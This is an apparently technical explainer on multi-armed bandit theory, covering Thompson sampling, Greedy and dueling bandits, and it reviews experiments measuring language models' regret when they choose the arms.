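Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution over each arm's mean. It usually starts from a uniform prior, under which every mean between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After an arm has given S rewards of 1 and F rewards of 0, Bayes' rule turns this prior into a Beta(S + 1, F + 1) distribution. Its average is (S + 1)/(S + F + 2), and it narrows as pulls accumulate. In each round the policy draws one value from each arm's distribution and plays the arm with the highest draw. It therefore plays each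 arm with the probability that this arm is the best, given the prior and the rewards so far.

In the run from the table, after the first five pulls, green has a Beta(2, 1) distribution and each of the others has a Beta(1, 2). Green gets the highest draw with probability 0.61, and each of the others does with probability 0.097. Blue's chance of being pulled doesn't fall just because the policy hasn't pulled it recently. Suppose the policy has pulled green so often that green's draws are all close to 0.4, while blue has still been pulled only once and returned 0. Blue's draw exceeds 0.4 with probability 0.6², or 36%, so the policy is very unlikely to go a long time without pulling blue.

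The method dates from 1933, but for decades nobody could prove much about its regret. Agrawal and Goyal gave the first finite-time analysis in 2012, with a bound of the same form as the one for UCB1. Kaufmann, Korda and Munos (2012), in *Thompson Sampling*, then matched the Lai-Robbins constant for rewards of 0 and 1. For every ε above zero, the regret is at most

(1 + ε) Σₐ Δₐ (ln T + ln ln T)/kl(μ(a), M) + C,

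where C depends on ε and on the arms' means but not on T. On the five arms the leading term is 9.9 ln T, as low as any consistent policy can go. Agrawal and Goyal later proved the same optimality, as *Finite-Time Regret of Thompson Sampling Algorithms for Exponential Family Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022) notes. The price of the better constant is C, for which the theorem gives no convenient value. The bound for UCB1 gives a number at a million rounds, and this one by itself does not.

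The UCB1 argument fails here because a random draw is not optimistic. Even after thousands of pulls, blue's draw falls below its true mean of 0.6 about half the time. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore compare the draw with a slightly lower level, which approaches 0.6 as blue collects pulls, and they must also show that blue collects enough of them. If blue had very few pulls by round t, the policy would have to have played only wrong arms for a long stretch of rounds. During that stretch, the wrong arms' distributions would narrow around 0.4 while blue's stayed wide, and blue's draw would have to fall below another arm's draw in every remaining round of the stretch. This is so unlikely that its probability, summed over all rounds, is finite. Once blue has enough pulls, green is played only if its own draw comes close to 0.6, which becomes rare after about 12.3 ln T pulls of green.

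*Learning to Optimize via Posterior Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2014) bounds Bayesian regret. The proof assumes that the problem is drawn from the same prior that the policy uses. Given the history, the played arm and the best arm then have the same distribution, so their UCB indices have the same average. The expected loss in a round is therefore the average amount by which the best arm's mean exceeds its index, plus the average amount by which the played arm's index exceeds its mean. The best arm's mean almost never exceeds its index, and the played arm's index exceeds its mean by at most about twice the bonus. This is the same per-round limit as for UCB1, so Bayesian regret is again of order √(KT ln T). The policy never computes the indices, which appear only in the proof.

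This guarantee is an average over the prior. With a uniform prior, it covers problems whose means are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and it does not bound the regret for the five arms in particular. If the real problems come from some other distribution, the proof step that equates the two arms fails.

### When Greedy does well

Greedy's linear regret is a fact about long runs with few arms and no prior knowledge, and each of those qualifications matters.

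When there are many arms, Greedy can miss the best one and lose little reward. Bayati, Hamidi and colleagues (2020), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms*, study problems with T rounds and K arms, where K is at least √T (for example, 1,000 arms over a million rounds). The arms' means come from a prior that puts a reasonable number of them near the top. Greedy will drop many good arms after a bad start, but it will probably keep playing some other near-optimal arm whose average stays high. For rewards of 0 and 1, its Bayesian regret is at most of order K or T/K, whichever is larger, up to logarithmic factors. With √T arms that is √T, the lowest rate possible. In the paper's simulations, a version of Greedy that uses a random subset of the arms beat both UCB and Thompson sampling, which spent too many rounds checking poor arms.

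*Annealed Softmax Greedy in Many-Armed Bayesian Bandits* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) extends this to softmax policies, which pick each arm with a probability that rises exponentially with its average reward. Earlier work by Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues showed that, with only a few arms, such a policy can have linear regret on some problems under any of the common schedules for making it greedier over time. The policy ignores how often it has tried each arm, so an arm with one unlucky pull is as likely to be picked as an arm with a thousand bad pulls and the same average.

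Prior knowledge also helps. Overman and Bayati gave Greedy a separate prior for each arm, so that it could start from sensible guesses instead of trying every arm. With many arms, it then beat UCB and Thompson sampling in simulation, even when the priors were noisy. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) gives an exact condition for Greedy to succeed when the agent knows a finite list of possible problems. This version of Greedy picks the problem on the list that best fits the data and plays that problem's best arm. It has sublinear regret, whatever data it starts with, exactly when knowing the mean of any suboptimal arm is enough to tell that the arm is suboptimal. Suppose the list contains the five problems in which one button has a mean reward of 0.6 and the rest have 0.4. A button with a mean of 0.4 can't be the best, so Greedy succeeds. The condition fails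 if the list also includes a problem in which green has a mean of 0.4 and every other button has 0.2. Greedy can then press green forever even when another button is best, because green's mean of 0.4 fits the added problem.

Greedy can also do well over short horizons if it gets some protection from early bad luck. Zhou, Li and Wang add α imaginary successes and β imaginary trials to each arm's record, so that an arm with S successes in N pulls scores (S + α)/(N + β). On the five arms with β = 0, their approximate upper bound on regret is 0.16 T·exp(−1.67α) + 4α. The first term is the regret from settling on a wrong arm, and the second is the regret from taking longer to drop the wrong ones. With α = 3, the bound is about 14 at T = 2,000 and about 1,090 at a million. These figures are rough because the proof needs large α and small gaps, but the formula stayed close to simulated regret at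 moderate α too. At T = 2,000, 9.9 ln T is 75, far above 14. A fixed α that suits the gaps and the horizon can go below this logarithmic minimum because the minimum applies only in the long run and only to consistent policies. With α and β tuned, the policy matched or beat Thompson sampling across a wide range of problems, including in versions that need no advance knowledge of the means or the horizon.

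### What the proofs use

The guarantees for UCB1 and Thompson sampling hold for any set of arms with rewards of 0 or 1, provided the policy and the problem meet certain conditions.

1. The policy follows an exactly specified rule in every round. The UCB1 proof turns on the fact that a wrong arm gets a pull only when its index is the highest. An agent that followed UCB1 in 99% of rounds and pressed green in the rest would lose an extra 0.002 a round, or about 2,000 over a million rounds. That nearly doubles the bound and makes the regret linear.

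2. The counts and averages are exact. The bonus allows for chance in the rewards, and it shrinks because chance evens out. Errors in arithmetic don't. If an agent always read blue's average as 0.1 too low and green's as 0.1 too high, the two would look equally good after any number of pulls.

3. The rewards are independent draws within a known range. Auer and colleagues point out that UCB1 needs slightly less than this: rewards of different arms may depend on each other, as long as the expected next reward of an arm, given its earlier ones, is always its mean. The range matters because it sets the size of the bonus. For rewards of 0 or 10 dollars, the bonus has to be ten times as large, and without that change the policy behaves much more like Greedy.

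4. The problem stays the same. Both algorithms weigh old rewards as heavily as new ones. If blue had averaged 0.6 over 9,000 pulls and its odds then dropped to 0.3, it would take another 18,000 pulls of blue to bring its average down to 0.4.

5. The rule is indifferent to the names of the arms. UCB1 computes every arm's index by the same formula, and Thompson sampling with a uniform prior starts every arm from the same distribution, so the bound is the same whichever button is best. A permanent extra 0.3 on green's index, for no reason except that it is green, would make the policy settle on green whenever blue is better by less than 0.3, as it is here.

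## What regret do language models incur when they choose the arms?

In a 2024 experiment, GPT-4 with a plain prompt stopped choosing the best of the five arms in half of its runs, about as often as Greedy does. Regret in later experiments has ranged from as low as UCB1's to higher than that of random play, and the result can change with the model, the prompt or the names of the buttons. Most of these experiments used small or inexpensive models over short horizons.

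### GPT-4 on the five arms

Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested 2023 versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, so their results are dated. The results still matter because later researchers reuse the paper's bandit problem, prompts and statistics.

Because GPT-4 was about ten times as expensive as GPT-3.5, the team tested it less. They ran GPT-3.5 on 48 combinations of prompt and temperature with 20 replicates each, but GPT-4 on only 10 of its 72 combinations, with 10 replicates each. With so few runs, total reward was too noisy to rank the policies. For example, the plainest prompt had a higher median reward than the one they judged successful. They therefore counted two kinds of failure instead.

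A suffix failure is a run in which the policy never chooses the best arm again after some round. Krishnamurthy and colleagues check from the halfway point, so at T = 100 a run fails if the policy never chooses the best arm in the last 50 rounds. A uniform-like failure is a run in which the policy keeps choosing all arms about equally often. They measure this by multiplying the least-chosen arm's share of rounds by five, the number of arms, so that perfectly even play scores 1.

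| Policy, five arms, T = 100 | Suffix failures | Evenness | Rounds spent on the button with the highest average so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 0.01 | 0.28 | 62% |
| UCB | 0.02 | 0.18 | 76% |
| Greedy | 0.48 | 0.05 | 100% |
| GPT-4, basic prompt: neutral wording, raw history, bare answer | 0.50 | 0.03 | 52% |
| GPT-4, basic prompt with summarised history | 0.60 | 0.07 | 99% |
| GPT-4, basic prompt, answering with a probability for each button | 0.00 | 0.41 | 45% |
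| GPT-4, hint to explore, summarised history, step-by-step reasoning | 0.30 | 0.09 | 93% |
| The same, with a second reminder to reason | 0.00 | 0.33 | 69% |

GPT-4 with the basic prompt failed as often as Greedy, but it pressed the button with the highest average in only about half of the rounds and tended to stay on one button for several rounds at a time. Summarising the history made GPT-4 behave very much like Greedy and fail in the same way. When the prompt asked for a probability for each button, the suffix failures disappeared, but GPT-4 spread its presses too evenly. In a longer test of that format, with 200 rounds and 20 replicates, the evenness score didn't fall over time, and the reward stayed well below that of the algorithms.

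Only the last configuration in the table avoided both failures. It combined a hint to balance exploration and exploitation, a summarised history, step-by-step reasoning, and a reminder to reason at the end of GPT-4's prompt. Without that reminder, the same prompt failed in three runs out of ten. Krishnamurthy and colleagues could not determine which change was responsible for the success, because the changes interacted. For example, adding only the hint to the basic prompt raised the suffix failure rate to 0.70.

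These rates are rough, since five failures in ten runs are compatible with a true rate from 19% to 81%, and no failures in ten runs with a rate of up to about 31%. The team therefore repeated the successful configuration with 40 replicates at T = 200. The suffix failure rate was 0.03, about the same as for UCB. When the team replaced only the summary with a raw history, the rate was 0.12. These rates probably reflect one failed run with the summary and five without it, and a split at least that uneven would occur in about one in five such experiments even if the history format made no difference. So this comparison alone gives only modest support to the idea that GPT-4 needed the summary.

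Twenty runs of 500 rounds give better evidence that the basic prompt's failures last. GPT-4 chose the best arm only a handful of times in more than 60% of the runs and nearly always in the others. Its average regret was therefore about 60 or more, compared with 80 for uniform play. GPT-3.5 did worse than GPT-4, and Llama 2 did worse than both. On the easier problem, with four arms and a gap of 0.5, most GPT-4 configurations avoided suffix failures and mostly acted like Greedy.

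Krishnamurthy and colleagues also tried to find out whether the failing models were too greedy or too random. They gave GPT-3.5 ready-made histories of 30 rounds and recorded its next choice. The results depended on which policy had produced the history. Even UCB chose the least-tried button 46% of the time after random play and 9% of the time after its own play. It is therefore hard to predict from a single choice how a policy will perform over a whole run.

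### The same problem with small open models

Two years later, Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *DORA Explorer*, gave the five arms to Llama-3.1 8B, a small open model, for 500 rounds. The prompt called the model a bandit algorithm and summarised the history, and the model had to name a button without reasoning first. They report regret directly, averaged over 20 runs for the language model and 1,000 for each algorithm. Their UCB is the version without a logarithm in the bonus.

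| Policy, five arms, T = 500 | Regret | Suffix failures | Rounds on the best arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | 17.6 | 0.01 | 82% |
| Thompson sampling | 25.7 | 0.00 | 74% |
| Greedy | 48.5 | 0.47 | 52% |
| Llama, temperature 0 | 90.0 | 0.90 | 10% |
| Llama, temperature 1 | 86.9 | 0.85 | 13% |
| Llama, temperature 1.5 | 34.6 | 0.00 | 68% |
| Llama with DORA | 28.7 | 0.00 | 70% |

Uniform random play would have a regret of 80, so Llama did worse than random choice at every temperature up to 1. Its figures at temperature 0 exactly match those of a policy that presses one button for all 500 rounds, if that button is the best one in 2 of 20 runs. Qwen-2.5 7B, another small model, had a regret of 36 out of a possible 40 over 200 rounds, with the same 90% rate of suffix failures. Summarising the history doesn't help a policy compare buttons if it only ever tries one.

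At temperature 1.5, exploration came from randomness and regret fell below Greedy's, but some answers were malformed. Gurjar and colleagues count each malformed answer as 0.2 of regret, the same as pressing a wrong button. But a malformed answer earns nothing and the best button earns 0.6 on average, so its regret under the usual definition is 0.6. The regret figures at high temperature are therefore somewhat too low.

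The paper's own method, DORA, leaves the model unchanged but replaces the way it picks an answer. The model lists candidate buttons, and DORA scores each one by the probabilities the model assigns to its words, with a penalty if some words are much less probable than others. It then draws a button at random, favouring high scores. A schedule makes the draw almost uniform at the start of the run and almost deterministic by the end. Llama reached 70% on the best button this way, so it could apparently make use of a record that covered all five buttons, although it didn't produce such a record without DORA.

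DORA's closeness to Thompson sampling calls for some caution because Gurjar and colleagues chose the weights in the score by comparing six settings on this same problem at T = 200, where regret ranged from 15.3 to 19.3. The schedule also requires a known horizon. On a nine-armed problem, without retuning, DORA's regret over 500 rounds was 45.9, compared with 46.7 for greedy, 43.3 for Thompson sampling and 30.8 for UCB.

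### Low regret on two arms

Some larger models have had very low regret on easier problems. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) told DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 that they were space explorers choosing between Planet X, which held gold with probability 0.75, and Planet Y, which held gold with probability 0.25. The models saw a raw history and answered with a single letter in each of 100 rounds, with 200 runs per condition. Always choosing X earns 75 on average, so regret is roughly 75 minus the reward. In the best settings reported, regret was about 0.8 for Gemini, 1.9 for GPT-4.1 and 2.3 for DeepSeek, compared with 25 for choosing uniformly at random.

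But the models almost always chose X in the first round, and X was the better planet. Wang and colleagues ran no condition in which Y was better, so the order of the options may partly explain the low regret.

In the other condition, both planets paid 0.25, yet the models usually stuck with one. At temperature 0, they chose the same planet at least 80% of the time in 90% to 97% of runs. After finding nothing, they switched planets only 3% to 9% of the time. This habit doesn't affect regret, because the arms are equal. Raising the temperature didn't produce useful exploration. When one planet was better, Gemini's rate of choosing it fell from 98% to 65% at temperature 2 with the widest sampling setting.

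The results of *TextBandit* (Lim, Damerla and colleagues, 2025) need even more careful reading. The paper tested four small open models over 500 runs of 25 rounds each, with feedback only in words ("you earned a token") and no step-by-step reasoning. In its main example, machine 1 pays with probability 0.30 and machine 2 with probability 0.65. Qwen3-4B chose the best arm 89.2% of the time, which on that problem means a regret of about 0.9, against 4.4 for random choice. Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1 8B and Phi-2 chose it 37.5%, 31.6% and 25.4% of the time. *TextBandit* reports 51.1% for Thompson sampling and concludes that Qwen3-4B significantly outperformed the classical algorithms.

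That comparison is unreliable for three reasons. First, the random baseline found the best arm 31.8% of the time, when it should find it 50% of the time with two arms. The experiments also included problems with three, four and five arms, and the average of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5 is about 32%, so the baselines probably average over all four sizes. Qwen3-4B stood out only with two arms. Second, the reward column is wrong. It lists 11,150 tokens for Qwen3-4B from 12,500 choices, which is exactly the number of times the model chose the best arm. A 65% machine would yield only about 8,125 tokens even if the model chose it every time. Third, if machine 2 was always the better one, a model that always answered "2" would beat every algorithm, and one that always answered "1" would do worse than chance.

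Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, compared human players with GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.0-Flash and DeepSeek-V3, and with the reasoning models o3-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and DeepSeek-R1, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. In games with two fixed arms and 10 rounds, even the models without reasoning had about the same regret as 45 people recruited online. In a second game, with four arms whose means drifted over 300 rounds, the models without reasoning accumulated regret much faster than 31 people in a laboratory, and reasoning brought the models to human levels only in some settings. The people also beat the standard algorithms in this game, which assume that the arms' means are fixed.

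### What the buttons are called

Unlike a bandit algorithm, a language model reads the names of its arms, and *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) measures how much those names matter. The problem has three arms with mean rewards of 75, 50 and 25, and in the main experiment the rewards are noiseless. Each run lasts ten rounds, and the model sees a summarised history. The paper tests OLMo-3.1 32B, Qwen3-32B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite ten times per condition in three scenarios: an explicit bandit problem, a farmer choosing fields, and a shop recommending clothes.

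The results are reported as normalised regret, which is regret divided by the most a policy could lose, here 50 a round or 500 in all. Random play scores 0.5. UCB1 scores 0.15 because it tries each arm once, losing 0, 25 and 50. Its exploration bonus never exceeds about 2 in ten rounds, so with rewards this large it behaves like Greedy. Without noise, Greedy always picks the best arm after the first three pulls.

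| Normalised regret across scenarios | Random strings as names | "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest", correct | The same, with highest and lowest swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB1 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.15–0.16 | 0.00–0.03 | 0.71–0.90 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 0.29–0.47 | 0.00–0.04 | 0.79–1.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.13–0.15 | 0.17–0.27 |

With meaningless names, Qwen and Gemini matched UCB1, but OLMo did not, because it often settled on an arm before trying the others. With correct names, Qwen and OLMo beat UCB1 by going straight to the best arm. With the names swapped, both did far worse than random play. In the clothing scenario, OLMo chose the worst arm in every round of every run.

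It's debatable how much of this is a failure to explore. Austin and colleagues count any influence of the names as a departure from correct behaviour. But the name "Highest Reward" is a claim about the arm's reward, and an agent with no reason to doubt the claim does well to act on it. Seeing a reward of 25 doesn't refute the claim, since the prompt doesn't give a maximum reward. In terms of Bayesian regret, the names act as a prior, and the experiment uses problems where that prior is wrong. Similarly, in the clothing scenario, Gemini's normalised regret rose to 0.56, its worst result, when the shop's customers in warm weather wanted heavy parkas.

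OLMo's response to shifted rewards is harder to excuse. Subtracting 100 from every reward gives means of −25, −50 and −75 but leaves every gap unchanged, so UCB1 would make the same choices, but OLMo did not. In the farm scenario with meaningless names, its normalised regret fell from 0.47 to 0.14 once the rewards were negative, and with swapped rank names it fell from 0.91 to 0.42. It apparently tried other arms after a negative reward, but a positive reward was enough for it to stay with the same arm.

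The format of the history also affected regret. Austin and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B either the summary or the full list of choices and rewards. With meaningless names, the summary lowered its normalised regret from 0.23 to 0.16 in the bandit scenario and from 0.38 to 0.15 in the farm scenario, and Qwen went from trying about two arms to trying all three. With ten runs per cell, the sizes of these effects are uncertain, but their direction matches the 2024 comparison with GPT-4. The summary helped much less with false names. With swapped ranks, it lowered regret in the bandit scenario only from 1.00 to 0.79.

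Changing the prompt's wording can reduce the regret caused by misleading names, but it can also increase regret when the names are correct. In the bandit scenario with swapped ranks, Qwen's regret was 395 out of 500. A warning that names might mislead cut it to 235, and the warning plus an instruction to explore cut it to 122.5. When the names were correct, the same additions raised its regret from 0 to 32.5 and then to 82.5. The prompt writer therefore has to guess in advance whether the names are reliable.

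Gemini may have resisted misleading names because it could reason for longer, rather than because it is a better model. Austin and colleagues limited OLMo and Qwen to 150 tokens of reasoning, roughly a hundred words, to save computing, but set no limit for Gemini. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the reasoning limit.

### Gathering evidence and using it

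Regret in a bandit run reflects both how well the player chooses which arms to learn about and how well it draws conclusions from what it learns. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre et al., 2026) separates these abilities with a game. One of four buttons shows red 90% of the time, and the other three show red half the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with up to three blocked in any round, and is then scored only on guessing which button favors red.

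Each player's shortfall from the best possible score, 67.8%, has two parts. The loss from sampling is the gap between 67.8% and the score an ideal reasoner would have averaged with the evidence the player collected. The loss from inference is the gap between the ideal reasoner's score and the player's actual score. People averaged about 61%, and the best models, such as GPT-5 mini, came close. Guiomar and colleagues ran eight models with little and with extended reasoning. Extended reasoning cut the loss from inference by 10.9 percentage points and the loss from sampling by only 3.0. Several models drew conclusions at least as well as people did, but every model sampled worse.

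Without extended reasoning, the buttons GPT-5 pressed were only slightly more likely than chance to be the odd one, given what it had already seen. With extended reasoning, the button it pressed had a 61% probability of being the odd one by the end of a 15-round game, and its final guess had an 80% probability.

The loss in this game isn't bandit regret, because pressing a button earns nothing. The best way to sample is to press the most likely button that isn't blocked, so a greedy rule is optimal, and a model loses points by pressing buttons too haphazardly. The game therefore can't test for the failure that GPT-4 showed in 2024.

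*Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits the loss at a later point, between a model's beliefs and its actions. Suppose a patient is ill with probability 0.6, and treating a healthy patient or failing to treat a sick one incurs a loss of 1. Treating has an expected loss of 0.4 and not treating 0.6. If a model puts the probability at 0.45, the best action given that belief is not to treat, which adds 0.2 to the expected loss. This is the belief loss. The optimisation residual is the expected loss of the action the model actually chooses minus that of the action matching its belief, and the two parts add up to the total regret of the decision. The residual can be negative, as when the model puts the probability at 0.45 but treats the patient anyway. The belief loss is then 0.2, the residual −0.2 and the regret zero.

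Sun and colleagues tested some of the strongest models of the time. Each problem showed a table of past cases with up to five yes-or-no features. The model reported a probability for a new case and, in separate queries, chose an action under nine different cost settings. With at most one feature, GPT-5.5 at medium reasoning effort had zero regret in every setting, as did Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high effort. With three and five features, regret appeared, mostly as belief loss. Some of that may come from an ambiguity in the task, since belief loss fell when they scored the same answers under a different reading of how the features combine. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.5 had large residuals even on the simplest tables. When given the probability, it still chose the matching action only 87% to 90% of the time.

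In each of these decisions, the model receives all its evidence at once and gets no feedback on its choice, so unlike in a bandit run, no choice affects what it can learn later. A greedy policy would do very well on such a test, because choosing the arm with the best average is correct when the table has no features. The test therefore can't expose the policy's failure to explore.

The strongest models have passed a test of using evidence, but there seems to be no published bandit regret curve for them. Nobody appears to have published even a 100-round run on the five arms for GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or the frontier models released since. The newest model with a regret figure from a bandit run is apparently Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a lightweight model that played ten rounds at a time. Since it already matched UCB1 when the arm names carried no information, larger models with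 room to reason would probably avoid the 2024 failures on such a simple problem. It is still untested whether they would do so after thousands of rounds, with noisy rewards and arm names that suggest the wrong answer.

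## What changes when the feedback is a comparison of two arms?

People often struggle to score something on a scale but can easily say which of two things they prefer. A dueling bandit models this kind of feedback. In each round, the agent picks two arms and learns only which one won. *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem* (Yue, Broder and colleagues, 2009; journal version 2012) set out the problem, using as its main example a search engine with several ranking methods. The engine mixes results from two of them into one list and counts a click as a vote for the method that supplied the result. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) applies the same model to votes between the outputs of two language models. Here the language models are the arms, and the policy is an ordinary algorithm.

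### A matrix instead of a list of means

An ordinary bandit problem has one unknown number per arm, its mean reward, while a dueling bandit has one per pair of arms, the probability that one beats the other. These probabilities form the preference matrix, in which the entries for "i beats j" and "j beats i" add up to 1 and an arm's entry against itself is one half.

The five buttons become a dueling bandit if the agent presses two of them and learns only which paid more, with a coin toss to settle ties. Blue then beats each of the other buttons 60% of the time, and any two of the other four are equally likely to win against each other.

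An example in which all five arms differ shows more of the theory. Arms A to E have hidden utilities of 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and an arm with utility u beats an arm with utility v with probability u/(u + v), as in the Bradley-Terry model. The agent sees only which arm wins each comparison.

| Probability that the row beats the column | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.556 | 0.625 | 0.714 | 0.833 |
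| B | 0.444 | 0.5 | 0.571 | 0.667 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.375 | 0.429 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| D | 0.286 | 0.333 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.667 |
| E | 0.167 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.333 | 0.5 |

When feedback is a comparison of two arms, the Condorcet winner takes over the role of the best arm. It is the arm that beats every other arm with probability above one half.

### Strong and weak regret

In a dueling bandit, the gap of an arm is the probability that the Condorcet winner beats it, minus one half. The gaps of B, C, D and E are 0.056, 0.125, 0.214 and 0.333, and A's gap is zero. Write Δ(a) for the gap of arm a, and aₜ and bₜ for the two arms in round t. Yue and colleagues proposed two ways of scoring a duel:

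strong regret = E[ Σₜ (Δ(aₜ) + Δ(bₜ)) ]

weak regret = E[ Σₜ min(Δ(aₜ), Δ(bₜ)) ]

Strong regret counts both arms, so it is zero in a round only if the Condorcet winner duels itself. Weak regret counts only the better of the two, so it is zero whenever the Condorcet winner takes part. Chen and Frazier (2017), in *Dueling Bandits with Weak Regret*, explain when each one fits. Weak regret suits a food-delivery app that suggests two restaurants, because the user picks the favourite if it is one of them. Strong regret suits a search engine that mixes two rankings, because the weaker ranking fills part of the page.

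Weak regret can stay at zero while strong regret grows linearly. This happens to an agent that duels A with B in every round. Its strong regret is 0.056 a round, or about 111 after 2,000 rounds and 55,600 after a million, because it has found the best arm but keeps testing it against a worse one.

Papers also define regret differently, so anyone comparing their figures has to check the definition. The same 2,000 duels of A against B give very different numbers under the definitions below. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi add the two gaps, as Yue and colleagues do. *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem* (Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues, 2013) and *Batched Dueling Bandits* (2022) average them, which halves the result. Chen and Frazier mostly count a regret of 1 for every round that falls short, whatever the gap. *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits* (Wu and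 Liu, 2016) also ignores the size of the gaps and scores each arm by the share of other arms it beats, so A scores 1 and B scores 0.75.

| Definition | Regret per round | After 2,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, sum of the two gaps (Yue and colleagues) | 0.056 | 111 |
| Strong, average of the two gaps (Zoghi and colleagues) | 0.028 | 56 |
| Strong, 1 unless both arms are the winner (Chen and Frazier) | 1 | 2,000 |
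| Copeland regret, from the share of arms beaten (Wu and Liu) | 0.125 | 250 |
| Weak, sum or binary version | 0 | 0 |

From here on, strong regret means the sum of the two gaps. Over 2,000 rounds, an agent that duels two different arms at random has a strong regret of about 583 and a weak regret of about 126.

Each pull of the best arm in an ordinary bandit tells the agent a little more about that arm. When an arm duels itself, the agent learns nothing, because the outcome is a coin toss whichever arm it is. The only choice with zero strong regret, dueling the best arm with itself, therefore gives no information. An agent that wrongly settles on B and keeps dueling it with itself loses 0.111 a round and never observes anything that could correct the mistake.

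### Interleaved Filter and the logarithmic bound

Yue and colleagues assumed that the arms have a true order from best to worst and that the preference matrix is consistent with it in two ways. Both conditions apply to any three arms with i better than j and j better than k, and both use the lead of one arm over another, which is the probability that the first beats the second, minus one half.

- Strong stochastic transitivity: i's lead over k is at least as large as i's lead over j and as j's lead over k.
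- Stochastic triangle inequality: i's lead over k is at most the sum of those two leads.

Arms A, B and C meet both conditions. A leads B by 0.056, and B leads C by 0.071. A leads C by 0.125, which is more than either of those leads and just under their sum of 0.127. Every Bradley-Terry model meets both conditions.

Under these assumptions, the Interleaved Filter algorithm first looks for the best arm, then compares the arm it finds with itself for the rest of the run. Its better version works as follows, where T is the horizon and K is the number of arms.

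1. Pick a candidate at random and duel it with each remaining arm in rotation.
2. Drop an arm once the candidate's win rate against it, after n duels, is above one half by more than √(ln(TK²)/n).
3. If some arm gets that far ahead of the candidate, make it the new candidate. Drop the old one, along with every arm that the old one was ahead of at that moment, even narrowly. Then start the counts afresh.
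4. When one arm remains, duel it with itself until round T.

With five arms and 2,000 rounds, ln(TK²) is 10.8, so a lead of Δ takes about 10.8/Δ² duels to confirm. For A against C that is about 690 duels. Each duel adds 0.125 to the strong regret, so the match adds about 87. In general, the regret from a match is of order (ln T)/Δ, as for a suboptimal arm in an ordinary bandit.

The rotation keeps the algorithm from spending long on poor arms. Confirming that C is better than D would take about 1,080 duels. But if D is the candidate, A is also playing D in the same rotation and will defeat it after about 240 duels, which ends all of D's matches. A knockout tournament lacks this protection. Yue and colleagues point out that it could spend arbitrarily long on three poor arms of nearly equal strength, with a large loss in every duel.

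The proof uses strong stochastic transitivity to show that step 3 is safe, since an arm that trails the old candidate is very likely worse than the arm that has just beaten that candidate. It uses the triangle inequality to limit the regret from the candidate's opponent. If B is the candidate and E the opponent, E's gap is at most B's gap plus B's lead over E, and the match ends early if that lead is large.

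What remains is to count the matches. Each new candidate is better than the last. In the worst case it is equally likely to be any of the better arms, so a run that starts with E goes through about three candidates on average before it ends with A. Thanks to the pruning in step 3, the expected number of matches is of order K. The expected regret, weak or strong, is then at most of order

(K/Δ) ln T,

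where Δ is the smallest gap of any wrong arm.

Yue and colleagues also proved a matching lower bound with the two-problem argument behind Lai and Robbins's theorem. In the first problem, a better arm always beats a worse one with probability ½ + Δ. The second problem moves one wrong arm, say D, to the top of the order and keeps the other arms in the same order. Only duels involving D can distinguish the two problems, so an agent that does reasonably well on both plays on the order of (ln T)/Δ² of them. Each of these duels adds at least Δ to the strong regret. The same holds for every other wrong arm, which gives (K/Δ) ln T again.

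Like other results of this kind, the upper bound has no stated constant, so it gives no number for a short run. If the constant were 1, the bound for arms A to E at T = 2,000 would be 684, which is more than the regret of 583 from choosing duels at random. Interleaved Filter also needs about 3,500 duels to confirm that A beats B, so a run of 2,000 rounds would usually end before the algorithm had settled on an arm.

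### Why weak regret can stop growing

The last step of the lower bound fails for weak regret, because a duel between A and D adds no weak regret. As long as A is one of the two arms in the duel, the agent can test any other arm against it without adding weak regret. Chen and Frazier's Winner Stays algorithm uses this. It scores each arm by its wins minus its losses and duels the two arms with the highest scores, breaking ties in favor of the arms that played last. The winner of one match stays on to meet the next challenger. A's score tends to rise with every duel it plays, so the chance that A loses its lead shrinks exponentially with each pass through the arms.

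Chen and Frazier prove that the weak regret of Winner Stays remains below a fixed limit however long the run, assuming only that a Condorcet winner exists. For arms A to E, their formula allows about 10,500 rounds in which A is not in the duel. That is more than five times the length of a 2,000-round run, so the limit guarantees nothing for a run of that length, although the algorithm did well in their simulations. A second version alternates the search with increasingly long stretches in which the current leader duels itself. Its strong regret grows like log T, the slowest growth possible under the lower bound.

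Low weak regret is therefore much easier to achieve than low strong regret. An agent can do this by finding the best arm and including it in every later comparison, without ever having to decide when to stop exploring.

### RUCB and Double Thompson Sampling

Real preferences often have no consistent order. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018) surveys the algorithms and lists what each assumes about the preference matrix. Interleaved Filter needs a total order as well as the two conditions above. Zoghi and colleagues checked such assumptions on 64 search rankers, using 4,000 simulated comparisons for each pair. In random subsets of these rankers, a total order became rapidly less likely as the subset grew, because the rankers beat each other in cycles. But at every subset size, more than 97% of subsets had a Condorcet winner.

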